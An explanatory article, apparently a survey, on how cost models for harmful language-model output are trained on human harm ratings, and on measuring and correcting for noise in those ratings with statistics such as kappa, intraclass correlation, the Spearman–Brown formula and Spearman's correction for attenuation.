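# Correcting agreement between cost models and human harm ratings for noise in the ratings

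## Cost models, human harm labels and the agreement between them

Large language models can write harmful text, such as abuse, dangerous medical advice or instructions for a crime. Developers fine-tune their models to produce less of it, which requires measuring harm in far more responses than people can read. They often use a cost model, a second neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, higher for more harmful responses. They train the cost model on human harm ratings and then check it against further human ratings. But raters make mistakes and interpret the same guidelines differently, so the measured agreement between the cost model and the raters reflects both the model's errors and noise in the ratings. Statisticians have methods for separating the two, most of them decades older than language models, but each relies on assumptions that harm ratings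 may not satisfy.

### From human labels to a score

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, set out the design that later work builds on or disputes. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a network on people's comparisons of responses, then adjust the language model (the "policy") so that its responses score well on that network. Dai and colleagues split the feedback into helpfulness and harm, because a detailed drug recipe is both helpful and harmful, and a flat refusal can be neither. A reward model scores helpfulness and a cost model scores harm. Each starts as a copy of LLaMA-7B, with the last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number.

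A training item for the cost model consists of a prompt, two responses *a* and *b*, and three human labels: a choice of the more harmful response, here *a*, and a safe or unsafe verdict on each. Let s be +1 for an unsafe verdict and −1 for a safe one, and let C be the cost model's score. The loss on that item, which training tries to make small, is

L = −log σ(C(a) − C(b)) − log σ(s(a)·C(a)) − log σ(s(b)·C(b))

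where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = ½.

The ranking term, −log σ(C(a) − C(b)), comes from the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, in which the chance that a rater picks *a* as more harmful depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 10 to every score leaves this term unchanged, so rankings alone give an order but no threshold between safe and unsafe.

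The two sign terms supply that point. Dai and colleagues imagine a response exactly on the border between safe and unsafe and give it a score of zero. An unsafe response should be judged more harmful than this borderline response, which has probability σ(C − 0) = σ(C). A safe response should be judged less harmful, which has probability σ(−C). Both expressions equal σ(s·C), so each safety verdict works as one more comparison, against the imagined response.

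Suppose *a* is unsafe and scores 1.5, while *b* is safe and scores −0.5. The ranking term is −log σ(2) = 0.13, and the sign terms are 0.20 for *a* and 0.47 for *b*. More than half the loss comes from *b*, whose score is correctly negative but close to zero, and training pushes that score further down.

When both responses are safe, the terms conflict, because the ranking term still raises the score of the slightly worse one. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), who propose a rival cost model trained on verdicts alone, argue that this pressure can push a safe response's score above zero. Their example fixes the score of a very safe response at −0.9 and solves for C, the score of a slightly worse but still safe response. Five responses to a prompt give ten comparisons but only five verdicts, and with that ratio the best-fitting C is about +0.1. But this undercounts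 the verdicts, since every comparison in the loss above includes its own two. The condition for the best score then becomes σ(C) = σ(−0.9 − C), which gives C = −0.45, well below zero.

The measurements by Pandit and colleagues are harder to dismiss. The Safe RLHF cost model classified 94 of 1,000 responses as safe, while human reviewers confirmed that at least 714 were. Pandit and colleagues attribute the gap to the model's sensitivity to keywords. For example, it gave a refusal that called a request "dangerous and unethical" a score of 0.70, which counts as unsafe.

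### Constraint and yardstick

During fine-tuning, the cost model acts as a constraint. Ideally, the policy would maximize reward while keeping C at or below zero for every response. Nobody can guarantee that for all possible responses, so Dai and colleagues constrain the mean cost instead, to at most 0 in their first round of training and at most −3 in the two later rounds. A multiplier sets the weight of cost against reward, rising while the mean is over the limit and falling once it is under. The mean can meet the limit even when single responses do not. For example, nine responses at −5 and one at +15 have a mean of −3. And because fine-tuning relies on the cost model's score, it does not penalize harmful responses that the model scores too low.

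Cost models are also used to evaluate finished policies quickly. Dai and colleagues call human evaluation the gold standard but too slow and expensive to rely on alone, so they trained a "unified" cost model on data from all three rounds and used it to compare successive policies. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, did the same with models from other developers. They also asked people to grade the safety of responses, counting grades of 3 or lower as unsafe, and found that the cost score crossed zero between grades 3 and 4, roughly matching the human cutoff.

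Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Your Guide Only When Certain*, used Safe RLHF's publicly released Beaver cost model as their main safety judge after checking it against 100 human-labelled responses. *SEDATE* (2026) uses the same model but divides each score by the length of the response. This division keeps the sign of each score but can change how the responses rank, so an agreement figure for the raw scores may not hold for the divided ones.

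### How raters produce the labels

Dai and colleagues collected the labels by following a procedure that *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes in detail. The prompts are mostly provocative questions that people wrote to draw harmful answers out of a model. Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model, answered each question several times. A contractor recruited about 70 raters from some 200 candidates, keeping those who matched the research team's answers on at least 90% of a test.

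A rater first decides whether a question and its response, taken together, pose a risk in each of 14 categories of harm, including hate speech, financial crime, privacy violation, self-harm and child abuse. The pair is labeled "safe" only if it poses no risk in any category, so a vicious question counts as safe if the response defuses it. Raters then see several responses to one prompt, with their safety labels, and rank them for harmlessness and, separately, for helpfulness. The harmlessness ranking must place every safe response above every unsafe one. A rater who thinks a label is wrong can flag it for the research team.

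The researchers introduced the two stages to fix an earlier process in which raters gave verdicts and rankings in one pass. Under that process, raters and researchers disagreed so often about what makes an answer to a harmful question harmless that much of the ranking data was unusable. Splitting the verdict into category questions raised agreement in quality checks by about 15%. The researchers also inspected at least a tenth of every batch and accepted the batch only if they agreed with 90% of the sampled labels.

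Some of these choices affect the errors that remain. If a rater mistakenly marks one of four safe responses to a prompt as unsafe, the ordering rule ranks it last, so that one mistake determines three of the six comparisons. The quality checks make raters consistent with the research team, but other people might still consider their ratings wrong. Only one person rated each of the 30,207 question–response pairs in the smaller BeaverTails release, so it can't be used to measure how much raters disagree. The larger release has an average of 3.34 ratings per pair. For the successor dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, Ji and colleagues switched to 19 categories and three levels of severity, and used AI to help with the labelling.

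### Figures for agreement

Anyone who checks a cost model against human labels must first decide which label to treat as correct, the "gold" label. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026) relies on a single annotator. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) has two, and uses one designated annotator's label for the 29 items on which they disagreed. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) also has two, who settled their disagreements by adjudication. Each of these conventions yields a single label but doesn't establish that the label is right.

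Researchers with gold labels report several statistics. The table shows ten invented responses. A rater has graded the severity of each from 0 to 9 and labels a response harmful if its grade is 6 or more. The cost model classifies a response as harmful if its score is above zero.

| Response | Human severity | Human verdict | Cost score | Cost model verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | safe | −4 | safe |
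| 2 | 1 | safe | −5 | safe |
| 3 | 2 | safe | −2 | safe |
| 4 | 3 | safe | −3 | safe |
| 5 | 4 | safe | 1 | harmful |
| 6 | 5 | safe | 2 | harmful |
| 7 | 6 | harmful | −1 | safe |
| 8 | 7 | harmful | 3 | harmful |
| 9 | 8 | harmful | 4 | harmful |
| 10 | 9 | harmful | 5 | harmful |

*Percent agreement* is the share of responses on which the verdicts match, here 7 of 10, or 70%. The accuracy figures developers publish for cost models are percent agreements, computed on either verdicts or choices between two responses.

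*Cohen's kappa* corrects for matches that would happen by chance. The rater labels 40% of the responses harmful, and the cost model classifies 50% as harmful. If the two sets of labels were independent, they would still match on 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 50% of responses. Kappa is the observed agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance: (0.70 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.40. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

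Correcting for chance agreement matters most when harm is rare. In *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026), two automated judges agreed on 361 of 400 responses, just over 90%, but of the 62 responses that one judge called unsafe, the other called 26 safe. Kappa calculated from these counts is about 0.59.

*Pearson's correlation* divides the covariance of the grades and scores by the product of their standard deviations. It reaches 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line, and for the table it is 0.92. *Spearman's correlation* is the same calculation on ranks, so it measures only how well the order agrees. For the table it is 0.94. Graded ratings need statistics of this sort. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), which uses harm scores from 1 to 5, reports Spearman's correlation and Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa that handles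 graded scales and more than two raters.

*The difference in harm rates* compares totals. The cost model's flag rate, the share of responses it labels harmful, is 50%, and the rater labels 40% harmful, so the difference is 10 percentage points. The model and the rater disagree on three responses, two false alarms and a miss, but the miss cancels one of the false alarms in the totals.

A cost model can do well on some of these measures and badly on others. Adding 4.5 to every cost score in the table leaves both correlations unchanged, but the cost model then flags nine out of ten responses. Agreement drops to 50%, kappa drops to 0.14, and the harm rates differ by 50 percentage points. A strong correlation supports using the scores to rank responses, but it is not evidence that zero is the right threshold. The term "proxy–gold gap" covers both imperfect agreement and a difference in harm rates.

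### Labels as measurements

To ask how much of the gap comes from the labels, one has to treat a label as a measurement of something. The simplest model is

Y = T + error

where Y is the label that one person gives to a response and T, the target harm value, is what the label should capture.

Random error differs from one rating to the next and averages zero over many ratings of the same response. If T is 6 on the severity scale and three raters answer 5, 7 and 6, their mean is correct. Systematic error recurs across ratings, so averaging does not remove it. If the guidelines lead raters to add two points whenever a response mentions drugs, and this one does, the three raters will answer 7, 9 and 8, and the mean will stay near 8 even with many more raters.

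Automated judges can err systematically too. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, GPT-4o-mini matched the human labels on 93% of 200 responses. In 13 of the 14 mismatches, it labeled a response safe that the humans had labeled unsafe.

If safe/unsafe verdicts are coded as 0 and 1 and T is also 0 or 1, a rater can err only upwards on a safe response and only downwards on a harmful one. The error then depends on T, so it is not pure noise. One remedy is to describe raters by two error rates, one for safe responses and one for harmful ones. Another is to define T as the share of some population that would call the response harmful. If T = 0.7, a randomly chosen person says "harmful" with probability 0.7, an error of +0.3, and "safe" with probability 0.3, an error of −0.7. The average error is 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.

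Those remedies give T different meanings, and the choice between them can't be made by calculation, because T depends on how harm is defined. Under the BeaverTails guidelines, raters should accept a garbled account of what happened on 6 January 2021, because the mistake doesn't bear on safety, law or morality, but reject a strongly partisan remark about a politician's supporters. If political misinformation counted as harm, a rater who followed the first instruction would be wrong. Pandit and colleagues count anything that could assist misuse as unsafe, whatever the user intended, which gives yet another T. In some areas, even experts may not share a single T. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports so little consistency among experts rating mental-health responses that, on one factor, the labels depended more on the rater than on the response.

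Suppose the definition is fixed, and a cost model and a set of human verdicts agree on 80% of responses. This agreement rate doesn't show how much of the 20% disagreement comes from errors in the cost model and how much from errors in the labels. The cost model may be perfect and the raters wrong on 20% of responses, or the reverse. Each may be wrong on about 11%, independently of the other. Or each may be wrong on 25%, with both wrong on the same 15% of responses. In that last case, their shared errors count as agreement, so the 80% figure overstates the cost model's accuracy.

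## Measuring the reliability of human harm ratings

Having several people rate the same responses helps show how much of the disagreement between a cost model and its labels comes from the raters, because independent raters judge the same harm but should make different mistakes. The more strongly their ratings correlate across responses, the more reliable a single rating is.

### Reliability as a share of variance

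Take the model Y = T + error, where the error averages zero and is unrelated to T. The variance of a single label is then σ_T² + σ_E², the variance of the target values plus the variance of the errors. Reliability is the first part as a share of the whole:

ρ1 = σ_T² / (σ_T² + σ_E²)

If two raters' errors are unrelated, the covariance of their labels is σ_T², because the labels share only T. Dividing this covariance by the variance of one label gives ρ1 again, so reliability equals the correlation between two interchangeable raters. If all raters make the same error on a response, that error adds to the covariance and makes the estimate of ρ1 too high.

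In the following invented example, three people rate the severity of four responses from 0 to 9.

| Response | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| Mean | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

With n responses and k ratings of each, the calculation needs two mean squares. The within-response mean square, MSW, adds up the squared distances of ratings from their own response's mean and divides by n(k − 1). Here it is 38/8 = 4.75, and it estimates σ_E². The between-response mean square, MSB, adds up the squared distances of the response means from the grand mean, multiplies by k and divides by n − 1, which gives 3 × 20/3 = 20. It estimates kσ_T² + σ_E², because a mean of k ratings still contains some error. Solving for the two variances and taking their ratio gives the one-way intraclass correlation:

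ICC(1,1) = (MSB − MSW) / (MSB + (k − 1)·MSW) = 15.25/29.5 = 0.52

About half the variance in a single rating comes from differences between the responses. Four responses are far too few for a usable estimate, but the calculation is the same with 400.

### Averaging several raters

Averaging k ratings leaves σ_T² alone and divides the error variance by k. Substituting σ_E²/k into the definition of reliability gives the Spearman–Brown formula:

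ρk = k·ρ1 / (1 + (k − 1)·ρ1)

If one rating has a reliability of 0.40, the mean of three ratings has a reliability of 1.2/1.8 = 0.67. Each additional rater then adds less, so reaching 0.80 takes six raters and reaching 0.90 takes fourteen. The formula assumes that the extra raters are as reliable as the first ones and that their errors are independent.

In *SCRIBE*, Kolling, Moussa and colleagues (2026) asked 921 people how strongly various properties apply to words, a task unrelated to harm. For words shown without context, single ratings had a reliability of 0.40 and means of eight ratings had 0.84, as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts. This match doesn't test the formula's assumptions, because the intraclass correlation for a mean of k ratings, (MSB − MSW)/MSB, is the same formula rearranged. Comparing the means from two separate groups of eight raters would test them.

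### Strict and lenient raters

The one-way calculation ignores which rater gave each rating. In the table, though, rater C is consistently stricter than rater A, with a mean rating of 6 compared with 2. In a crossed design, where every rater rates every response, researchers can separate these differences in strictness from random error.

Differences between the raters' means account for 32 of the 38 units of squared distance within responses, and the other 6 are residual. Dividing by the degrees of freedom gives a rater mean square of 32/2 = 16 and a residual mean square of 6/6 = 1. The estimated variances are (20 − 1)/3 = 6.33 for responses, (16 − 1)/4 = 3.75 for raters and 1 for the residual.

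This gives two reliabilities. Counting strictness as error gives 6.33/(6.33 + 3.75 + 1) = 0.57, called ICC(2,1). Leaving it out gives 6.33/(6.33 + 1) = 0.86, called ICC(3,1). The higher figure is appropriate for measuring how well the cost scores correlate with the ratings when the same people rate every response, because adding a constant to one person's ratings doesn't change a correlation. It is too high when a large team divides up the responses, because a mild response rated by C can then score higher than a worse one rated by A. Strictness also matters when someone uses the ratings to set a threshold or estimate a harm rate.

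The residual still combines careless mistakes with a rater's settled opinion about a particular response. To separate the two, the same people must rate the same responses twice.

### Why reliability changes with the responses

Suppose two raters each judge 90% of harmful responses and 90% of safe responses correctly (a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9), and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 0.81 + 0.01 = 82% of responses, whatever share of the responses is harmful. Cohen's kappa, which for interchangeable raters is the same variance ratio as ρ1, depends heavily on that share.

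| Truly harmful | Each rater flags | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 82% | 0.64 |
| 20% | 26% | 82% | 0.53 |
| 5% | 14% | 82% | 0.25 |
| 2% | 12% | 82% | 0.12 |

Consider 1,000 responses of which 50 are harmful. Each rater correctly flags 45 of the 50 but also flags 95 of the 950 safe ones. Most flags are false alarms, and the two raters' false alarms fall mostly on different responses. The raters haven't become any less accurate, but there is less real harm for them to agree about. In general,

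κ = π(1 − π)(Se + Sp − 1)² / (q(1 − q))

where π is the true share of harmful responses, Se and Sp are sensitivity and specificity, and q is the share each rater flags.

Safety training produces this kind of shift. Raters labelled 57% of the question–response pairs in the smaller BeaverTails release unsafe, and those responses came from Alpaca-7B, which had little safety training. If fine-tuning lowers that figure to 5%, the same raters will have a much lower reliability on the new model's responses, so a reliability measured on the base model's outputs can't be used for them.

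The same thing happens with graded ratings, where psychometricians call it range restriction. If σ_T² is 4 and σ_E² is 2, reliability is 0.67. If training removes the worst responses and σ_T² falls to 0.5, reliability falls to 0.20. When the error variance stays constant, the new figure follows from the old one:

ρ_new = 1 − (1 − ρ_old) × V_old/V_new

where V is the total variance of single ratings. But the error variance may well change too. Raters can't err downwards at the bottom of the scale, and the harm that survives training may be harder to recognize. It is safer to measure again.

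Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, demonstrated the effect with KR-20, a coefficient for yes/no checklists that treats the items as repeated measurements, as the intraclass correlation treats raters. Zhu simulated sets of 210 responses, each marked on ten items by a judge that got 4.72% of verdicts wrong, the error rate of Claude Haiku 4.5 on a real set of short science answers. With the judge's error rate held constant, KR-20 averaged 0.01 when every response had the same chance of satisfying an item and 0.68 when those chances ranged from 0.1 to 0.9.

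The Spearman–Brown formula accounts for the upper figure. With chances spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.9, the reliability of a single item is 0.175, and ten such items give 1.75/2.575 = 0.68. Doubling the judge's error rate can leave the coefficient almost unchanged if the responses become more varied. Zhu found 0.451 with 10% errors and 0.457 with 20% errors on a more varied set. On the real answers, KR-20 was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones. Zhu studied an automated judge and varied the responses rather than the raters, but any reliability that is a ratio of variances depends on spread in the same way.

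### Measured reliability of harm ratings

Van Doren and Ford (2025), in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, sent 726 adversarial prompts, half of them with images, to four models. Seventeen annotators graded the responses from 1 ("not at all harmful") to 5 without knowing which model had written them, giving about 16 ratings per response. Krippendorff's alpha, which compares disagreement within responses to disagreement across the whole set, was 0.80 overall. For individual models, it ranged from 0.53 for Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 0.82 for GPT-4o.

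Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, put the same prompts to four newer models, had 12 annotators rate the responses, and reported agreement for all eight models. The annotators also marked which harmless responses were stock refusals, such as "I can't help with that".

| Model | Stock refusals | Other "not at all harmful" | Exact agreement | Alpha | AC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
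| GPT-4o | 63% | 18% | 79% | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Qwen Omni | 40% | 26% | 67% | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Qwen VL Plus | 31% | 30% | 60% | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Pixtral 12B | 2% | 36% | 46% | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Pixtral Large | 1% | 44% | 46% | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1% | 79% | 71% | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 13% | 76% | 64% | 0.28 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 0.4% | 73% | 62% | 0.28 | 0.93 |

GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 received the lowest grade equally often, in about 81% of ratings, but their alphas are 0.94 and 0.36. Refusals probably explain much of the difference. They appear to count as a sixth level, below 1, in the agreement figures, because the reported agreement for Claude Sonnet 3.5 is otherwise too low. Its responses were rated "not at all harmful" 89% of the time, so even raters who graded at random in those proportions would match on about 80% of responses, far above the reported 64%.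 If refusals are a separate level, GPT-4o's harmless responses are spread over two levels that people can easily tell apart, while nearly all of Claude Sonnet 4.5's are on one, so GPT-4o's alpha partly measures how well people recognize a refusal.

Alpha also depends on details of the calculation. Both papers count 47,408 ratings for the first four models, but alpha for Claude Sonnet 3.5 is 0.53 in the first paper and 0.28 in the second. The last column shows Gwet's AC2, which assumes less chance agreement when most ratings fall in one category. AC2 is high for the Claude models and GPT-5 because their raters seldom differed by more than one grade. But it is not a share of variance, so it can't replace ρ1 in corrections that divide by reliability.

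Expert raters aren't necessarily more reliable. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, three psychiatrists attended a 90-minute calibration session and then each rated the same 360 responses to mental-health prompts. ICC(2,1) was 0.19 for the severity of potential harm, with a 95% interval from 0.10 to 0.27, and 0.16 for its likelihood. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised these figures only to 0.41 and 0.37. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a reliability of 0.80 for severity would require averaging ratings from about 18 psychiatrists.

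Some of that unreliability came from differences in strictness. One psychiatrist gave an average of 3.8 out of 5 for whether a response made the limits of an AI adviser clear, while another averaged 2.1 and gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses. Range restriction may also have contributed, since the second psychiatrist's severity ratings averaged 4.73 out of 5 and had little room to vary. Disagreement also varied by model and was largest for Claude 4 Sonnet on severity and for GPT-5 on stating limits. The paper warns that reliability measured on one model may not hold for another.

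Studies with two raters and simple verdicts report higher figures. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two annotators agreed on 92.6% of prompt–response pairs, with a kappa of 0.66. The first called 161 pairs harmful and the second 103. These figures are consistent with a sample of 1,050 pairs and 78 disagreements, including 68 where only the first annotator saw harm, so most of the disagreement seems to come from a difference in strictness. The annotators called 10% to 15% of this sample harmful, but the four models whose rates the paper gives produced harmful responses only 1.5% to 3.1% of the time, so kappa would probably be lower on an ordinary sample of their outputs.

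In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two experts classify the actions of AI agents operating a phone as safe, unsafe or not useful. Kappa was 0.78 on 158 representative actions and 0.75 on 40 borderline ones. The borderline sample is too small to show whether such cases are harder.

Some published agreement figures don't measure reliability because they don't compare human raters with one another. *BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected ten human labels per item, but its 81.6% figure is the humans' agreement with labels chosen by a vote of five language models. The benchmark had also dropped every item on which fewer than four of the five models agreed, which probably removed many hard cases.

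An earlier comparison seems at first to contradict the effect of prevalence. For BeaverTails, Ji and colleagues gave four models 140 prompts, ten for each category of harm. The human annotation team, GPT-4 and a classifier trained on BeaverTails then judged every response. The three evaluators disagreed more on the two less aligned models, Alpaca-7B and Alpaca-13B, than on Vicuna-7B and gpt-3.5-turbo, which gave safe responses more often.

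These were raw agreement rates, however. Ji and colleagues suggest that the evaluators share a view of what is safe but differ somewhat over what is unsafe. Suppose two raters each correctly label 98% of safe responses (specificity) but only 80% of harmful ones (sensitivity). When harmful responses fall from 50% to 5% of the total, raw agreement rises from 82% to 95%, because the raters agree more often on safe responses. Their kappa still falls, from 0.63 to 0.52. Raters can therefore agree more often on a safer model's responses while distinguishing between those responses less reliably.

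### More raters or more responses

The best way to divide a labelling budget depends on what the labels are for. When the goal is to estimate an average, such as a policy's mean severity, collecting k ratings for each of n responses, all from different raters, gives a sampling variance of (σ_T² + σ_E²/k)/n. A budget of B ratings allows n = B/k responses, so the variance becomes (kσ_T² + σ_E²)/B, which is smallest when k = 1. With ρ1 = 0.40, rating each response three times makes the variance 80% larger than rating three times as many responses once each. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a related result by Dorner and Hardt that, under certain assumptions about binary comparisons, a large enough budget is better used to label new items than to relabel old ones.

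Repeat ratings become worthwhile when new responses are expensive, for instance because each comes from a long session with an agent. If obtaining a response costs c times as much as rating it, the best number of ratings per response is √(c(1 − ρ1)/ρ1). With ρ1 = 0.40 and c = 6, the best number is three.

A study can collect one rating per response and still use many raters. If the same k people rate everything, the variance of the average contains the term σ_rater²/k, which extra responses don't reduce. With the variances from the crossed example, a single rater leaves at least 3.75 units of variance even after a million responses. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) reports a related effect on DICES, a set of chatbot conversations rated for safety. The best number of raters for a comparison, by one error measure, rose from 40 to 100 when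 the analysis accounted for how each person behaved across items.

The Spearman–Brown formula gives the number of raters needed when each response must have its own reliable label, for example to check a cost model's individual mistakes. Pilot data can help decide intermediate cases. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), a study of how well people can evaluate explanations of artificial neurons, plotted expected error against cost for different numbers of raters and chose two raters for each of 90 inputs.

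Estimating reliability itself requires at least two ratings for some of the responses. For a one-way design, the standard error of ICC(1,1) is roughly

(1 − ρ1)(1 + (k − 1)ρ1) × √(2 / (k(k − 1)(n − 1)))

With ρ1 = 0.40 and 600 ratings in total, the standard error of the estimate of ρ1 is 0.049 with two ratings per response, 0.044 with three or four, and 0.054 with ten. A reasonable plan is to collect one rating for most responses and three or four for a random subset, drawn separately from each policy's responses. Selecting likely harmful responses for the subset would widen its range of harm and make the ratings look more reliable than they are for the policy's ordinary output.

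## Correcting a correlation for unreliable labels

Researchers who know the reliability of their harm ratings can estimate how strongly the cost model would correlate with ratings free of random error. The psychologist Charles Spearman published the method in 1904. It takes a single division, but the result can be badly wrong if the reliability estimate is imprecise or if the errors aren't random.

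### Spearman's formula

As before, let Y = T + E, where E is the rating error, and let C be the cost score. The covariance between cost scores and labels has two parts:

cov(C, Y) = cov(C, T) + cov(C, E)

If the rating errors are unrelated to the cost scores, the second part is zero and the noise leaves the covariance as it was. It does widen the spread of the labels, though, because their variance is σ_T² + σ_E² instead of σ_T². A correlation is a covariance divided by both standard deviations, so

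r(C, Y) = cov(C, T)/(σ_C σ_Y) = r(C, T) × σ_T/σ_Y = r(C, T) × √ρ1

The last step uses the definition of reliability, ρ1 = σ_T²/σ_Y². Noise in the ratings shrinks the correlation to √ρ1 times its noise-free value, an effect statisticians call attenuation. They reverse it, or disattenuate the correlation, by dividing by √ρ1.

Suppose cost scores correlate at 0.45 with single ratings whose reliability is 0.40. The estimated correlation with T is 0.45/√0.40 = 0.71. Means of three ratings have a reliability of 0.67, so the same cost scores should correlate with them at about 0.71 × √0.67 = 0.58. Dividing 0.58 by √0.67 gives 0.71 again, but dividing it by √0.40, the correction for single ratings, gives 0.92 and makes a middling cost model look excellent. This mistake is easy to make when a paper reports the reliability of single ratings but correlates the cost scores with means.

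When some responses have more ratings than others, using the average number of ratings overstates the reliability of the means. If half the responses have one rating and half have five, the average is three ratings per response, but the single ratings contribute most of the noise. The error variance of the means is σ_E² times the average of 1/k, which is 0.6 in this example. With ρ1 = 0.40, their reliability is therefore 0.53, compared with 0.67 if every response had three ratings.

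One way to avoid choosing the wrong term is to split the ratings into two equal groups. *Estimating and interpreting nonlinear receptive field of sensory neural responses*, a study of how neurons respond to sound, does this by splitting six repeats of each sound into odd and even halves. It correlates the model's predictions with the average of each half, takes the mean of the two correlations, and divides it by the square root of the correlation between the halves. The numerator and denominator are then both based on averages of three repeats.

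Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde (2020) point out in *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* that a larger sample doesn't remove attenuation and only brings the observed correlation closer to its attenuated value. They also show that when errors grow in proportion to the quantity being measured, attenuation depends on that quantity's average as well as its spread. For instance, if raters disagree more about severe harm, a reliability estimated from a harmful set of responses won't apply to a mild set, even if harm varies equally in both.

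The derivation assumes that the errors average zero and are unrelated to both T and C. Whether this is true depends on how T is defined. If T is the average grade that some population would give a response, and the raters are a random sample of that population, the assumptions hold by construction, because any mistake the whole population shares is part of T. If T is the correct reading of a written rule, the assumptions can easily fail. For example, raters may all overlook the same coded slur, and a cost model trained on their labels may fail to detect it too, which makes cov(C, E) nonzero.

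Spearman (1910) reported that the formula had "met with much opposition". He defended it by arguing that an uncorrected correlation depends as much on how well people measured two things as on the things themselves.

### Correcting the human side only

Spearman's full formula divides by the reliability of both measurements:

r(X, Y)/√(ρ_X ρ_Y)

Correcting for noise in both measures suits a psychologist who wants the relation between two abilities and has only an imperfect test of each. But a released cost model normally returns the same score for the same prompt and response. Developers train and evaluate policies with those scores, mistakes included, so the correlation should reflect the mistakes, and only the human ratings should be corrected for noise. The web article *Correction for attenuation* calls this a single correction and recommends it to anyone who wants to predict a true score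 from an observed one. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), which compares correlations between questionnaire scales in people and in language models, corrects only the human correlations because the models have no equivalent reliability.

In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing*, Parkinson, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 3,669 ratings of how safe 494 street images looked, and found that a classifier's output correlated with the ratings at 0.262. Disagreement between raters limited the attainable correlation to 0.737, which implies a reliability of 0.54 for the image averages and only about 0.14 for a single rating. Dividing by this limit gives a corrected correlation of 0.262/0.737 = 0.36. Although the ratings were very noisy, the noise explains only a small part of the classifier's weak performance.

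A developer can also measure a cost model's reliability by training it several times from different random seeds and correlating the scores. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, did this for networks that predict how authentic an image looks to people. They trained each architecture ten times and used the average correlation between pairs of runs as its reliability. They then combined this with the human reliability to find the highest correlation they could expect.

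Suppose retrained cost models correlate with one another at 0.80. Correcting for unreliability in both the ratings and the models gives 0.45/√(0.40 × 0.80) = 0.80, compared with 0.71 when correcting for the ratings alone. The higher figure estimates how well the average score of infinitely many retrained models would track harm. It is useful for judging a training method, and a developer could get close to it by averaging scores from several runs. But it overstates how well any single run tracks harm, including the one the developer released. *Pixels over Symbols* (2026) describes the two-sided formula for comparing models with people but reports uncorrected correlations, because it focuses more on how well the models match human behaviour than on their reliability across seeds.

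Even the one-sided figure of 0.71 has limited uses. Schumacker's *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients* repeats the psychologist Paul Muchinsky's warning that correction doesn't improve the measurements or make them predict better. The cost model in the example will still correlate at 0.45 with the next person's ratings. The corrected 0.71 also isn't comparable with another cost model's uncorrected 0.60, which may be the better result.

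### When noise looks like a failing cost model

Attenuation can make a cost model appear to fail on a safer policy. Suppose the cost model's true correlation with harm is 0.71 on responses from both a base model and its safety-trained version. The base model's responses vary widely in harm, with a true variance of σ_T² = 3. If the rating error variance is σ_E² = 2, a single rating has a reliability of 0.60 and the observed correlation is 0.71 × √0.60 = 0.55. Safety training removes the worst responses and reduces σ_T² to 0.5. With σ_E² unchanged, reliability falls to 0.20 and the observed correlation to 0.71 × √0.20 = 0.32.

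Dividing each correlation by the square root of its own reliability gives 0.71 for both policies, so this drop doesn't show that the cost model fails to recognize the kinds of harm that survived training. If a developer measured reliability only on the base model and used that figure for both policies, the second corrected value would be 0.41, and the cost model would still appear to miss those harms.

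In practice, the true correlation will probably fall too. Suppose the cost score is C = T + U, where U is the model's own error and has a variance of 3 for both policies. Then

r(C, T) = σ_T/√(σ_T² + σ_U²)

which is 0.71 for the base model and 0.38 for the safety-trained one. The cost model's errors are as large as before, but the differences between responses are now smaller, so the same errors disturb the order more. The observed correlation falls to 0.17, and correcting it properly gives 0.38.

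The correlation of 0.38 limits how well the cost model can rank the safer policy's responses, but it doesn't show that the model has become less accurate. A better check is the variance of the cost scores multiplied by 1 − r², where r is the corrected correlation. Assuming a straight-line relation, this product estimates how much the scores vary between responses with the same true harm. Here it is 3 for both policies. If it rose after safety training, the cost model would be making larger errors on the new responses.

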